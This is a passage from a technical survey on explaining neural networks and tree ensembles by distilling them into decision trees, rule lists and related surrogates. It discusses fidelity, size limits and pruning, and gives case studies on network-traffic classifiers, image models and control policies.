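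With one test per unit, a network of $N$ units can produce up to $2^N$ paths. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes a conversion that ends a path once only one output is possible, as in the first row of the table. Monke and colleagues still expect scaling problems on image tasks. They also think that tests combining many inputs are too complex to read directly, so they use the tree to calculate how much each input contributes to the output.

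### How many regions a network has

A linear region is a set of inputs that switch the same units on. The network above has four. In some networks the number doubles with every layer. The function

$$t(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

takes two units and draws a single peak, rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two peaks, because the second copy's input rises and then falls through the whole range. Ten copies in a row use 20 units and draw 512 peaks. If the network outputs "yes" wherever the result is at least 0.5, its answer changes 1,024 times, so an exact tree needs 1,025 leaves to describe a network with one input. A tree with 100 leaves has a fidelity of at most 55%, since most of its leaves cover long stretches where "yes" and "no" alternate evenly.

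Telgarsky used such a zigzag in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) to prove that some small deep networks have no small shallow equivalent. A shallow network needs exponentially many units even to approximate these deep networks (*Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey).

However, the zigzag requires particular weights. Its slope doubles with each copy and reaches 1,024 after ten. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that the size of the weights, by its measure, must grow exponentially with depth. If each copy is scaled to less than half its height, its output never reaches the point where the next copy peaks, and further layers add no peaks.

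Ordinary networks seem far from this extreme. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick proved that for networks with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of units. In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), they trained networks with three layers of 32 units on MNIST and counted regions along lines through the images. The theory predicts about 96, one per unit, and the counts stayed close to that throughout training. Corrupting the labels, so that the network had to memorize them, raised the count only slightly.

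A line is a very thin slice of the input space, though, and a tree has to cover all of it. According to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), the expected number of regions for $N$ units and $n_0$ inputs is at most of order

$$\frac{(TN)^{n_0}}{n_0!} \quad \text{if } N > n_0, \qquad 2^N \quad \text{otherwise},$$

where $T$ depends on the network's parameters. With $T = 1$, a network of 96 units would have around 4,600 regions on two inputs. On 784 pixels the limit is $2^{96}$, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$. The 60,000 training images of MNIST can fall into at most 60,000 of these regions, so a tree that has to match the network only on those images can be much smaller. It could still have tens of thousands of leaves.

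### The smallest exact copy of a tree ensemble

The conversion gives an exact tree but not necessarily the smallest one. Researchers have computed the smallest for another kind of teacher, the tree ensemble, which is a group of decision trees that vote on the output, such as a random forest. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) search for the smallest single tree that gives the same output as the ensemble on every possible input.

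Their program first collects all the thresholds in the ensemble. These cut the input space into boxes, or cells, and the vote is constant within each cell. For a rectangular block of cells $R$, the least possible depth of an exact tree is

$$\Phi(R) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if every cell in } R \text{ has the same output,} \\ \min\limits_{\text{thresholds}} \bigl(1 + \max\{\Phi(R_{\text{left}}), \Phi(R_{\text{right}})\}\bigr) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

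The program computes $\Phi$ for smaller blocks, stores the results and reuses them. It can also skip many thresholds, because once the left part needs a tree at least as deep as the right part, moving the threshold further right only enlarges the left part and can't reduce the depth. Variants of the method minimize the number of leaves instead.

The number of blocks limits what the program can handle. With nine inputs and seven thresholds per input, there are about 134 million cells and $10^{14}$ blocks. Vidal and colleagues still found provably smallest trees for a range of practical datasets.

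Vidal and colleagues also proved that the smallest tree is never deeper than the sum of the depths of the ensemble's trees. An ensemble of 21 trees reaches this limit if each tree tests a different bit and votes for its value, and the majority decides the output. The ensemble contains only 21 tests, but the smallest single tree that copies it has a depth of 21 and 705,432 leaves. Vidal and colleagues report that ordinary ensembles usually stay below the limit. According to *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023), an exact tree can still grow too large to interpret, and many of its regions do not help to classify any actual samples.

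Finding the smallest tree and checking that a given tree is an exact copy are both NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case of either problem in a reasonable time. Vidal and colleagues prove this using 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of on-off variables satisfies a list of conditions, each on three variables. One way to see the connection is to write each of $m$ conditions as a small tree that votes "yes" when the condition holds, and to add $m-1$ trees that always vote "no". The ensemble then outputs "yes" only if all $m$ conditions hold at once, so checking whether a single "no" leaf is an exact copy solves the 3-SAT problem.

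Another option is to keep the ensemble but remove unnecessary trees. Vidal and Ferry describe a method that alternates between pruning the ensemble and searching for an input on which the pruned and original ensembles disagree. It stops when no such input exists. Newer versions of the method search only among plausible inputs, which permits more pruning but no longer guarantees agreement on unusual ones.

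Readers can also query a tree that is too large to read. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) translates each path into linear constraints and uses a solver to answer queries about them. In the paper's example, a tree classifies a cup of water as liquid if the room temperature plus the warming from a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. Given only that the room is at −10 degrees, the solver finds that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. These answers describe the tree, so they hold for the teacher only as far as the tree's fidelity allows.

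### Limits on size and pruning

The simplest way to get a smaller tree is to stop its growth at a fixed depth or number of leaves. Alternatively, one can let it grow and then cut branches off, which is called pruning. Cost-complexity pruning minimizes

$$D + \alpha L,$$

where $D$ is the share of inputs on which tree and teacher disagree, $L$ is the number of leaves and $\alpha$ is the price of a leaf. As $\alpha$ rises, the branches that add the least fidelity per leaf go first.

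Pruning tends to remove the branches for rare cases first. Suppose one branch with five leaves receives 20% of inputs, and replacing it with a single leaf would give the wrong output for 5% of them. The replacement lowers fidelity by one percentage point, or 0.25 points for each of the four leaves saved. Another branch with five leaves receives 0.4% of inputs, and replacing it would give the wrong output for half of them. This lowers fidelity by only 0.05 points per leaf saved, so pruning removes the rare branch first, even though the teacher's behaviour varies most there.

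Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, compared four ways to limit the size of a tree distilled from a random forest that detects attacks on computer networks. Limiting depth gave the worst balance of size and fidelity. Limiting the number of leaves did nearly as well as cost-complexity pruning, but pruning was better at fidelities above 0.9. Their own method, top-$k$ pruning, keeps the $k$ branches that receive the most inputs. It performed about as well as cost-complexity pruning and lets the user choose directly how much to read. It also discards rare cases by design, which Jacobs and colleagues defend by arguing that the least-used branches often reflect overfitting to the training data.

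The deep nodes of a tree have little data. If each test splits its inputs evenly, 60,000 images are reduced to about seven per node after 13 tests. With so few examples, a test can separate the classes perfectly by chance. Suppose eight images reach a node and the teacher labels four of them "cat" and four "dog". A pixel that is bright or dark at random separates the two groups perfectly with a probability of 1 in 128. Among 784 such pixels, about six would do so, and CART's criterion cannot distinguish them from a pixel that matters. With 13 random inputs, the number of inputs in the heart-disease task, the expected number of perfect separators is 0.1.

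A large number of inputs makes accidental matches likely with real pixels, as it does with coin flips, even though pixels don't behave like coin flips in other ways. TREPAN's artificial inputs don't solve this problem for images, so it is hard to tell whether a rare branch describes the teacher or an accident of the sample, and pruning removes both kinds of branch.

### Better search and other kinds of node

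CART is greedy, so it may produce larger trees than necessary. Vidal and Ferry report that, in several studies, exact search improves accuracy on new data by a few percentage points. This gain is useful but much too small to turn a tree of thousands of leaves into one that fits on a page.

Much larger reductions are possible if the tree no longer has to copy the teacher. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) used a solver to maximize reward directly over trees with at most seven tests. In 8 of 13 small control tasks, the resulting trees came close to the best possible reward. In one task, a robot crosses a three-dimensional grid of 125 cells. A tree that copied the optimal policy exactly had 68 tests, but a tree with seven tests earned just as much reward.

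Vos and Verwer compared their directly optimized trees with those from VIPER, a program that distills a teacher policy into a tree and gives more weight to important states. On a 12-by-12 grid of slippery ice with holes, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and the optimized tree scored 0.68, where 0 is the score of random actions and 1 is that of the best policy. VIPER's tree had leaves for a part of the grid that the teacher often visits but the tree never reaches, which left too few leaves for the part where it kept falling into holes. Copying a complex teacher can therefore be a poor way to get a good small policy. But the optimized tree need not act as the teacher does, so reading it reveals little about the teacher.

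The search also needs a complete description of the task and a lot of time. Within two hours, the solver proved its tree was the best in only seven of the 13 tasks. On noughts and crosses, which has 2,424 states, the solver's tree scored 0.43 after two hours, while VIPER's scored 0.80.

A decision diagram saves space by letting branches merge. Vidal and Ferry note that this avoids exponential growth for functions like parity and keeps more data at each node. For the parity of 20 bits, a diagram only has to track whether the count of ones so far is odd or even, which takes 39 tests instead of the roughly one million in a tree. The majority of 21 bits takes 121 tests, one for each pair of running totals of zeros and ones from 0 to 10. A single decision can still take 20 or 21 tests, and because many paths lead to the same node, a reader can no longer write one rule for each output.

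Oblique tests also shorten trees, but each node contains more to read. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024) gives the number of weights in $k$ tests on $n$ inputs as $k(n+1)$. A tree with 15 oblique tests on 784 pixels therefore has 11,775 weights, while a tree with 15 axis-aligned tests has only 15 pixel positions and 15 thresholds. The soft trees that researchers have fitted to image classifiers have the same drawback.

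### Training the teacher to be easy to copy

Engineers who are still training the network can also make the teacher simpler. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) introduced a method called tree regularization, which trains a network to minimize

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda\,\Omega(W),$$

where $W$ stands for the network's weights, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\Omega(W)$ measures how complex a tree has to be to copy the network. To compute $\Omega$, the program fits a tree to the network's current outputs and takes the average number of tests on the path of an input. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) gives the same definition and adds that the fitting procedure keeps its accuracy setting fixed, so that the tree can't become small merely by copying the network badly.

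Training a network by small adjustments to its weights requires knowing how each adjustment would change the penalty. A fitted tree doesn't provide this, because it changes in jumps as the weights change. *Beyond Sparsity* therefore trains a second function to estimate the average path length from the weights alone. The function's training examples are weight settings, some chosen at random, for which the program has already fitted a tree.

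The penalty measures the effort of following one decision, and a tree can score well on it and still be very long. Suppose every test sends half of the remaining inputs to a leaf and the other half on to the next test. The average path length is

$$1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots < 2,$$

whether the tree has ten leaves or a thousand. Rare cases hardly count here either, so the penalty does little to discourage complicated behaviour on unusual inputs. Tree regularization also produces a different network from the one that ordinary training would have produced. It doesn't help anyone who wants to understand an existing model.

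### Adding up one-level trees

A tree can be deep because it has to combine many small pieces of evidence, as in the majority function. A weighted sum does this more compactly. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *DeforestVis*, replace the deep tree with several one-level trees, called decision stumps, each of which tests a single input. They fit the stumps with AdaBoost, an algorithm that adds one stump at a time and gives more weight to the inputs that the earlier stumps got wrong. A stump with error rate $e$ gets a vote of

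$$\alpha = \ln\frac{1-e}{e},$$

and the sign of the weighted sum of votes decides the output.

On a breast-cancer dataset with nine inputs, three stumps agreed with the teacher on more than 97% of the training examples, and 11 stumps agreed on all of them. On a diabetes dataset with eight inputs, eight stumps reached over 90% agreement, and the best surrogate reached about 96% with many more stumps. Both teachers were favourable because they were "explainable boosting machines", which themselves mainly add up the effects of separate inputs. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues chose this type because it led to fewer rules than the alternatives they tried.

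Stumps suit the way people seem to read rules. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for exploring longer rules, and Chatzimparmpas and colleagues point out that the tool's users almost always looked at no more than two conditions at a time. But the output depends on the stumps' combined votes, so a reader has to add them up. Stumps with error rates of 10%, 25% and 30% have votes with weights of about 2.20, 1.10 and 0.85. The last two add up to 1.95, so those two stumps can never change the output. A reader couldn't tell this from the three rules without their weights. In the diabetes surrogate, six stumps tested insulin, with three pointing towards diabetes and three away from it.

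A sum of stumps also can't express an interaction between inputs. Take the teacher that outputs "brake" when exactly one of two switches is on, and let $f$ and $g$ be the total votes that depend on each switch. To match the teacher, $f(\text{on}) + g(\text{off})$ and $f(\text{off}) + g(\text{on})$ would have to be positive, while $f(\text{on}) + g(\text{on})$ and $f(\text{off}) + g(\text{off})$ would have to be negative. Both pairs add up to the same total, so this is impossible with any number of stumps. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues intend their tool for tables with at most several tens of meaningful columns, so it isn't meant for pixel data.

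### Small trees for network traffic

The best results for small surrogates on large inputs come from Trustee, which Jacobs and colleagues wrote to examine classifiers of network traffic. Trustee fits a CART tree to a random sample of the data, finds inputs on which the tree and the teacher disagree, adds them to the data with the teacher's answers, and repeats. It keeps the tree with the highest fidelity and prunes it. It then runs the whole procedure several more times and returns the tree that agrees most with the others. This last step matters because runs can differ. In a few of 50 runs on the same forest, the tree's average agreement with the others was only about 80%.

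One teacher was a convolutional network that reads the first 784 bytes of a connection and classifies whether the traffic comes from a virtual private network (VPN). Trustee copied it as a tree with seven nodes, three of them tests, and the tree matched all of the network's outputs on the test data. All three tests used bytes near the start of the file, which contain addresses and other header information. Most of the VPN recordings lacked a header that the other recordings had, so the same byte position held different kinds of information in the two classes, and the network had learned to recognize this difference in how the recordings were made.

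Jacobs and colleagues then changed those three bytes in the VPN examples to resemble other traffic. The tree would misclassify all of the altered examples, but the network's accuracy stayed the same because it could use other bytes that revealed the recording format. The network's performance fell to about that of a coin flip only when they altered the first 128 bytes. The tree had perfect fidelity on the original data and correctly revealed a fault, but it did not capture most of what the network could do.

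Another classifier read 4,480 inputs, each representing one bit of a packet header. A tree of at most 47 nodes copied it with a fidelity of 0.99, measured by the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. The tree's top tests used a counter in the header that happened to differ between the computers generating attacks and those generating normal traffic. After the researchers removed this counter and other prominent inputs and retrained the classifier, it still scored 0.990 on the original dataset. On traffic from a university campus, the original classifier averaged 0.282 and detected none of 1,344 denial-of-service attempts. Both trees could be small because the training data contained such easy shortcuts.

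The random forest was harder to copy. It used 78 measurements to distinguish 13 kinds of attack from normal traffic, and its surrogate tree had 899 nodes. Jacobs and colleagues pruned the tree to its top three branches, one of which identified Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server reveal the contents of its memory. That branch tested only the size of the server's largest reply. Without this input, the timing of the replies separated the Heartbleed examples almost as well, because the attacker had left the connection open in all of them. The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection, and the forest missed all of them.

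Top-$k$ pruning would normally have removed the branch that led to this discovery, because the test data contained only three Heartbleed examples, compared with 680,000 examples of the most common attack. The branch survived because Jacobs and colleagues had duplicated examples of the rare classes until all 14 classes were equally common, which raised Heartbleed's share to about 7%. They could do this because Heartbleed already had a label.

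## Image classifiers

A test on a single pixel makes a poor rule because the same pixel shows different things in different pictures. "Heart rate above 120" means the same thing for every patient, but "the pixel in row 14, column 14 is brighter than 0.5" may be true because of white fur, snow or an overexposed wall, and a darker exposure of the same photograph can make it false. *Making decision trees accurate again* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) reports that ordinary decision trees trail neural networks by as much as 40 percentage points of accuracy on TinyImageNet200, a set of small photographs of 200 kinds of object.

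Moving a digit by two pixels can change such a tree's prediction. Suppose a handwritten 1 has a stroke two pixels wide, in columns 14 and 15. If the digit moves two pixels right, the stroke fills columns 16 and 17, and every pixel that was bright is now dark. Any test on one of those pixels now gives a different result, so the image takes a different branch at the first such test and may end at a leaf for another digit. Shifts of up to two pixels horizontally and vertically give 25 positions, and the tree may need separate branches for many of them, whereas a convolutional network reuses its weights at each position.

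Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by letting each tree node test the whole image, or by replacing only the network's last layers with a tree. The small, accurate trees come from the second approach, and they don't explain how the rest of the network turns pixels into features.

### A soft tree that copies a whole network

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, copied a convolutional network that reads the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each node $i$ of their tree has a filter $w_i$, with one weight for each of the 784 pixels, and a bias $b_i$. It sends an image $x$ to the right with probability

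$$p_i(x) = \sigma\bigl(\beta(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

and to the left with the remaining probability. A larger $\beta$ makes the decisions sharper. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits, and the chance of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. The tree is "soft" because every image reaches every leaf with some probability. Frosst and Hinton took the output from the likeliest leaf. Averaging over all the leaves was marginally more accurate, but every filter would then have been part of every explanation.

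Because the probabilities change smoothly with the weights, Frosst and Hinton could choose the size of the tree in advance and train all the filters together, as in a neural network. Some nodes sent almost everything to one side and stopped learning, so Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven use of the two branches. The penalty halves with each level down the tree, since a node near the bottom may receive two digits in unequal numbers and be right to split them unevenly.

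The tree had a depth of 8 and therefore 255 filters. Trained on the correct labels, it reached an accuracy of at most 94.45%, while the convolutional network reached 99.21%. Trained on a blend of the correct labels and the network's own predictions, it reached 96.76%. This distillation closed about half of the gap, but the tree still made four times as many mistakes as the network. These accuracies imply that the distilled tree's fidelity was between 95.97% and 97.55%.

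Handwritten digits are an easy case. On a dataset of numerical measurements of printed capital letters, a distilled tree of depth 9 reached 81.0% accuracy and its teacher, a group of networks, reached 95.9%, so the tree's fidelity was at most 85.1%. The inputs weren't pixels, which suggests that a poor choice of inputs isn't the only obstacle to high fidelity.

The 255 filters and their biases contain 200,175 numbers. A path to one leaf passes eight filters, so checking a single decision by hand could take 6,272 multiplications. A reader can instead look at each filter as a picture, which sometimes works well. In a smaller tree of depth 4, one node near the bottom only had to separate 3s from 8s, and its filter responds to the two areas where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8. In a tree for the board game Connect 4, the filter at the root separates games with pieces along the edges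 from games with pieces in the centre.

The filter for 3s and 8s is easy to read because only two digits are left at that point. A filter near the root divides all ten digits into groups, so its picture mixes evidence about all of them. Even a clear picture shows only which way each pixel pushes the decision, which depends on the total across pixels. Following the more probable branch at each node can also lead to a leaf that doesn't decide the output. Suppose the root sends an image right with probability 0.55 and left with probability 0.45. If the next node on the right splits its share evenly between two leaves, each gets 0.275. If the node on the left sends 0.9 of its share to one leaf, that leaf gets 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 and decides the output.

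Frosst and Hinton meant the tree to replace the network when someone needs an explanation, and it suits that purpose better than auditing the network. The tree's filters explain its own decisions, including mistakes the network doesn't make.

A pixel tree is easier to read when it sends each image down a single path and uses fewer weights. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, cite such a tree, an oblique one trained directly on MNIST pixels. It has 75 nodes, 37 of them tests, and is 94.31% accurate, about the same as the soft tree without distillation. Its weights show the pen strokes that distinguish a 4 from a 9. A version with 33 nodes is about 90% accurate.

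### Sparse trees on a network's internal features

Hada and colleagues obtained much better trees by copying only part of the network. They wrote the network as $f(x) = g(F(x))$, where $F$ is the convolutional layers, which turn an image into a list of features, and $g$ is the layers that turn the features into a label. Their tree takes the features as inputs and copies only $g$.

The tests are oblique, but a penalty drives most of their weights to zero. Training minimizes

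$$\sum_{n} \text{loss}\bigl(y_n, T(z_n)\bigr) + \lambda \sum_{i} \lVert w_i \rVert_1,$$

where $z_n$ holds the features of image $n$, $y_n$ is its label and $\lVert w_i \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights in node $i$. The algorithm, Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO), starts from a complete tree with random weights and works upwards from the leaves. Each leaf takes the commonest label among the images that reach it. For each test, TAO works out which branch would currently give each image the better output, then fits a sparse linear rule that sends as many images as possible the right way. It repeats these passes until the total stops improving. A node whose weights all reach zero sends every image the same way, so TAO removes it.

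One teacher was VGG16, a convolutional network that Hada and colleagues trained to recognize 16 kinds of object in photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. Its last convolutional layer outputs 8,192 features. A tree with 39 nodes used 1,366 of them and reached 92.10% accuracy, compared with the network's 93.21%. Those accuracies are consistent with any fidelity from 85.3% to 98.9%, but a class-by-class comparison of the outputs showed that the tree and the network nearly always agreed. The smallest useful tree had one leaf per class, used 408 features and reached 90.44% accuracy. The trees still needed all 13 of the network's convolutional layers, which have about 14.7 million weights.

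Good features alone were not enough, since CART, given the same 8,192 features, produced a tree with 1,381 nodes and 78.8% accuracy. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán separated the effect of the tests from that of greedy search in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*. Their teacher was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

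| Tree on the same 400 features | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned, fitted by CART | 5,567 nodes | 76.6% |
| Axis-aligned, fitted by TAO | 4,400 nodes | 78.2% |
| Sparse oblique, fitted by TAO | 12 leaves | 88.3% |

Better search gained less than two points, while oblique tests gained ten and made the tree small enough to fit on a page. The layers that the tree replaces add up evidence from many features. Like the majority function, this takes a very large tree when each test uses only one input. The readable tree has 11 tests but 1,298 non-zero parameters, so a typical test still adds up more than a hundred features, and separating coats from shirts takes 193.

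The layers this tree replaces contain most of LeNet-5's parameters but do only a small share of its computation. They have 59,134 parameters, while the convolutional layers in the usual form of LeNet-5 have only about 2,600. The network reuses the convolutional parameters at hundreds of positions, so about 86% of its multiplications take place before the tree begins.

A tree that matches the network's outputs might still use the features differently. Hada and colleagues tested this by changing the features inside the network. Features in VGG16 are never negative, so if a node sends an image right when $2a - b$ is at least zero, setting $a$ to zero sends every image with a positive $b$ left. By combining such changes along a path, they could direct all images to any chosen leaf of the tree. When they made the same changes in the network itself, it gave nearly all images that leaf's label.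 The changes involved about 200 of the 8,192 features. When they instead removed every feature that the tree does not use, the network classified about as well as before. This is stronger evidence than matching outputs, because it shows that the network relies on the features the tree uses.

The version of the tree with one leaf per class groups objects by their surroundings. Airliners are near school buses and fire engines, speedboats are near killer whales and bald eagles, and goldfish, which the training photographs show in bowls, have their own branch. Hada and colleagues suggest that the network may therefore misclassify an eagle standing on a road.

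Neither team can say in general what a feature represents. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán can show which part of the image it responds to, because each unit in a convolutional layer receives input from a limited area. One of their tests separates bags from shoes mainly by features that respond to the upper left, where a bag has a corner and a shoe leaves a gap. They found an oddly shaped bag that both the network and the tree misclassified as a shoe. When they drew in the missing corner, both classified it correctly. Knowing the location was enough to correct that mistake, but a reader still doesn't know what else in that area would activate the same features.

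The sparse tree is also readable partly because VGG16 happens to concentrate the evidence for each class in small groups of features. Hada and colleagues used a reversible rotation to mix these features, which preserved all the information. An oblique tree with no limit on its weights did just as well as before, since it could undo the rotation. When they forced the tree to use few weights, accuracy fell to 88.7%.

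### Trees on top of a network

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Neural-Backed Decision Tree, which replaces only a network's final layer, where each class has its own list of weights. The method makes each list a leaf, repeatedly pairs the most similar leaves or groups, and gives each group the average of its members' weights. At every node, the tree compares the image's features with the weights of the two branches to give each branch a probability. It outputs the leaf with the largest product of probabilities along its path. In ResNet18, a common convolutional network, the final layer for ten classes has about 5,000 of some 11 million weights.

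On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the tree reached 76.60% accuracy and the original network 77.23%. The loss is small for a tree, but Wan and colleagues had trained the network further with a penalty for taking wrong branches in the tree. The results without that penalty are better evidence of how well a tree can copy an existing model.

| Dataset | Original ResNet18 | Tree without the penalty | Tree with the penalty |
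|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 94.97% | 94.38% | 94.82% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 75.92% | 61.93% | 77.09% |
| TinyImageNet200, 200 classes | 64.13% | 45.51% | 64.23% |

Although the tree replaced only one layer, its fidelity to the original network without the penalty could be at most 86.0% with 100 classes and 81.4% with 200. Adding the penalty makes the tree accurate, but the network it describes has then been trained to fit the tree.

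The method takes names for the nodes, such as "animal" and "vehicle", from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns by kind. These names are guesses, so Wan and colleagues tested one by running images from 71 new classes through a tree trained on ten others. The node that separates animals from vehicles sent 74.79% of the images down the correct branch, compared with 66.08% for the original network.

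The surveys by Wan and colleagues also give mixed support. Participants saw three images, one of them misclassified, and had to find it from the explanations alone. They answered correctly 237 times out of 600 with the tree's decisions and 87 times with heatmaps of important pixels. Guessing would give about 200. Some mistakes were impossible to find because the tree's explanations left out the last decision, where about 37% of its errors occur. In another survey, participants classified badly blurred images with the help of both models and sided with the tree in 52% of responses. Wan and colleagues count this as a gain in trust, but much of that trust was misplaced, since the tree was right in only 30% of the examples.

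ProtoTree, from Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, puts pictures in the nodes. The convolutional layers of ResNet50 divide an image into a 7-by-7 grid and describe each of the 49 patches by a list of numbers. Each node stores one such list, the prototype $p$, and finds the patch $\tilde{z}$ closest to it. The probability of going right is

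$$\exp\bigl(-\lVert \tilde{z} - p \rVert\bigr),$$

which is 1 for an exact match and falls as the distance grows. Because the node searches the whole grid, a red throat counts wherever it appears, so this tree avoids the problem of the shifted digit. After training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image and prints that patch in the node.

For 200 species of bird, the tree had about 202 prototypes, used at most nine for any one image and reached 82.2% accuracy. Conventional networks reached up to 87.5% on images of the same size. An ensemble of five trees reached 87.2%, but had 1,008 prototypes to read. Nauta and colleagues report a fidelity of 0.999, which measures agreement between the soft tree and a version of it that shows a single path. They trained the tree and the convolutional layers together, so there was no separate teacher to copy.

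Nauta and colleagues call the result fully simulatable. A person can follow the sequence of nine pictures, but can't work out whether a patch matches without running ResNet50's convolutional layers, which have over 20 million weights. A person can also misread the pictures. Nauta and colleagues found that the model's measure of similarity sometimes differs from a person's, and that a printed patch doesn't show whether its colour or its shape matters. The pictures did reveal that one tree used a green leaf to tell a grey catbird from a black tern, which the training photographs usually show against sky or water.

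### Rules for vision transformers

Many newer vision models are transformers, which cut an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this spreads information across the network and makes it harder to find units that stand for one thing. In *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) therefore replaced the transformer's last layer with 128 units and retrained the model so that each unit is nearly on or off, few are on at once, and images of the same class switch on similar units. A rule learner then produced a rule list over the units.

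A list of ten rules classifies ten kinds of scene with 94% accuracy, and a list of 43 rules classifies 43 kinds of traffic sign with 98%. But the sign rules use about 44 different units, roughly one per class, so the transformer has already done most of the classification and the rules do little more than match units to classes. On the ten scenes, an ordinary transformer reached only 76% accuracy, so the rules can agree with it on at most 82% of images, which makes them a poor surrogate for it even though they classify more accurately.

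NeSyFOLD, an earlier method from the same line of work, takes its rules from convolutional networks. On the same datasets, its rules contained 36 conditions on average, against about 12 for the later method, and were about ten points less accurate than the network. On the ten scenes, they were 21 points less accurate.

Names for the units remain unreliable. Padalkar and Gupta's program names each unit after the objects in the image areas that activate it most. In three rules for bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens, the unit named "bed" responded to beds, but the other two responded to mixtures of things. Concept bottleneck models avoid this by training units to match names that people chose beforehand. *From Embeddings to Equations* (2025) instead fits short formulas to the outputs of large pretrained vision models. It leaves tracing those outputs back to parts of the image for future work.

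The table compares these surrogates and hybrids by how much of the network they replace.

| Work and task | Part replaced | Size | Accuracy | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frosst and Hinton, digits | Whole network | 255 filters of 784 weights | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Hada and colleagues, digits | Layers after the convolutions | 27 nodes | 98.33% | 99.39% |
| Hada and colleagues, 16 kinds of object | Layers after the convolutions | 39 nodes | 92.10% | 93.21% |
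| Wan and colleagues, 1,000 kinds of object | Final layer, with retraining | 1,000 leaves | 76.60% | 77.23% |
| Padalkar and Gupta, 10 kinds of scene | Final layer, with retraining | 10 rules | 94% | 76% |

Only the soft tree covers the whole path from pixels to labels, and its teacher classified handwritten digits. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) still described existing rule extraction as mostly limited to small fully connected networks. Its method reached fidelities of 90.3% to 92.7% with about 4 to 11 rules on four small benchmarks without photographs. The rules test units inside the network, and the paper leaves open how, in general, to express such units in terms of complex inputs.

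## Control policies that act on pixels

An agent is harder to copy than a classifier, whether or not the inputs are pixels, because a surrogate's mistakes can lead it into situations the agent never encountered.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Suppose a surrogate has 99.9% fidelity on the states its teacher visits, and an episode lasts 200 steps. A classifier with that error rate would average 0.2 mistakes on 200 inputs. In the worst case for an agent, the first mistake leads to an unfamiliar state and every later action is wrong too. The probability that the agent has made a mistake by step $t$ is then $1 - 0.999^t$, so it takes about 19 wrong actions on average over the 200 steps.

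Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and the surrogate errs on a share $\varepsilon$ of the teacher's states, then over $H$ steps

$$\text{cost of surrogate} \le \text{cost of teacher} + H^2\varepsilon.$$

Doubling the length of an episode can therefore quadruple the damage, and in some tasks it does.

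Ross and colleagues demonstrated the problem in two video games. In a racing game, a person steered a kart around a track that floats in space, and a simple linear controller learned to imitate the steering from a shrunken image of the screen. Training on more of the person's laps did not stop the controller from falling off, because the laps were much alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The controller trained to imitate it often got stuck against obstacles, because it had no examples of how to get free.

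The remedy was DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which repeatedly refits the copy using the expert's actions in the states the copy reaches. In the simplest form of DAgger, the expert plays only in the first round. After a set number of rounds, DAgger keeps the copy that does best in validation. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart never fell off the track.

DAgger measures the error rate $\varepsilon$ on the states that the copy itself reaches, which gives a better bound:

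$$\text{cost of surrogate} \le \text{cost of teacher} + uH\varepsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right after it. With $u = 5$, 200 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the surrogate's total cost exceeds the teacher's by at most 1. But if one mistake can ruin the whole episode, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound is no better than before.

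### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, created VIPER, the program that Vos and Verwer compared with their optimized trees, by adapting DAgger to decision trees. To find the states where a mistake is expensive, VIPER relies on the fact that many teachers estimate how good each action is, as well as choosing one. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the total future reward that the teacher expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ for the total it expects from its own choice. The weight of a state is

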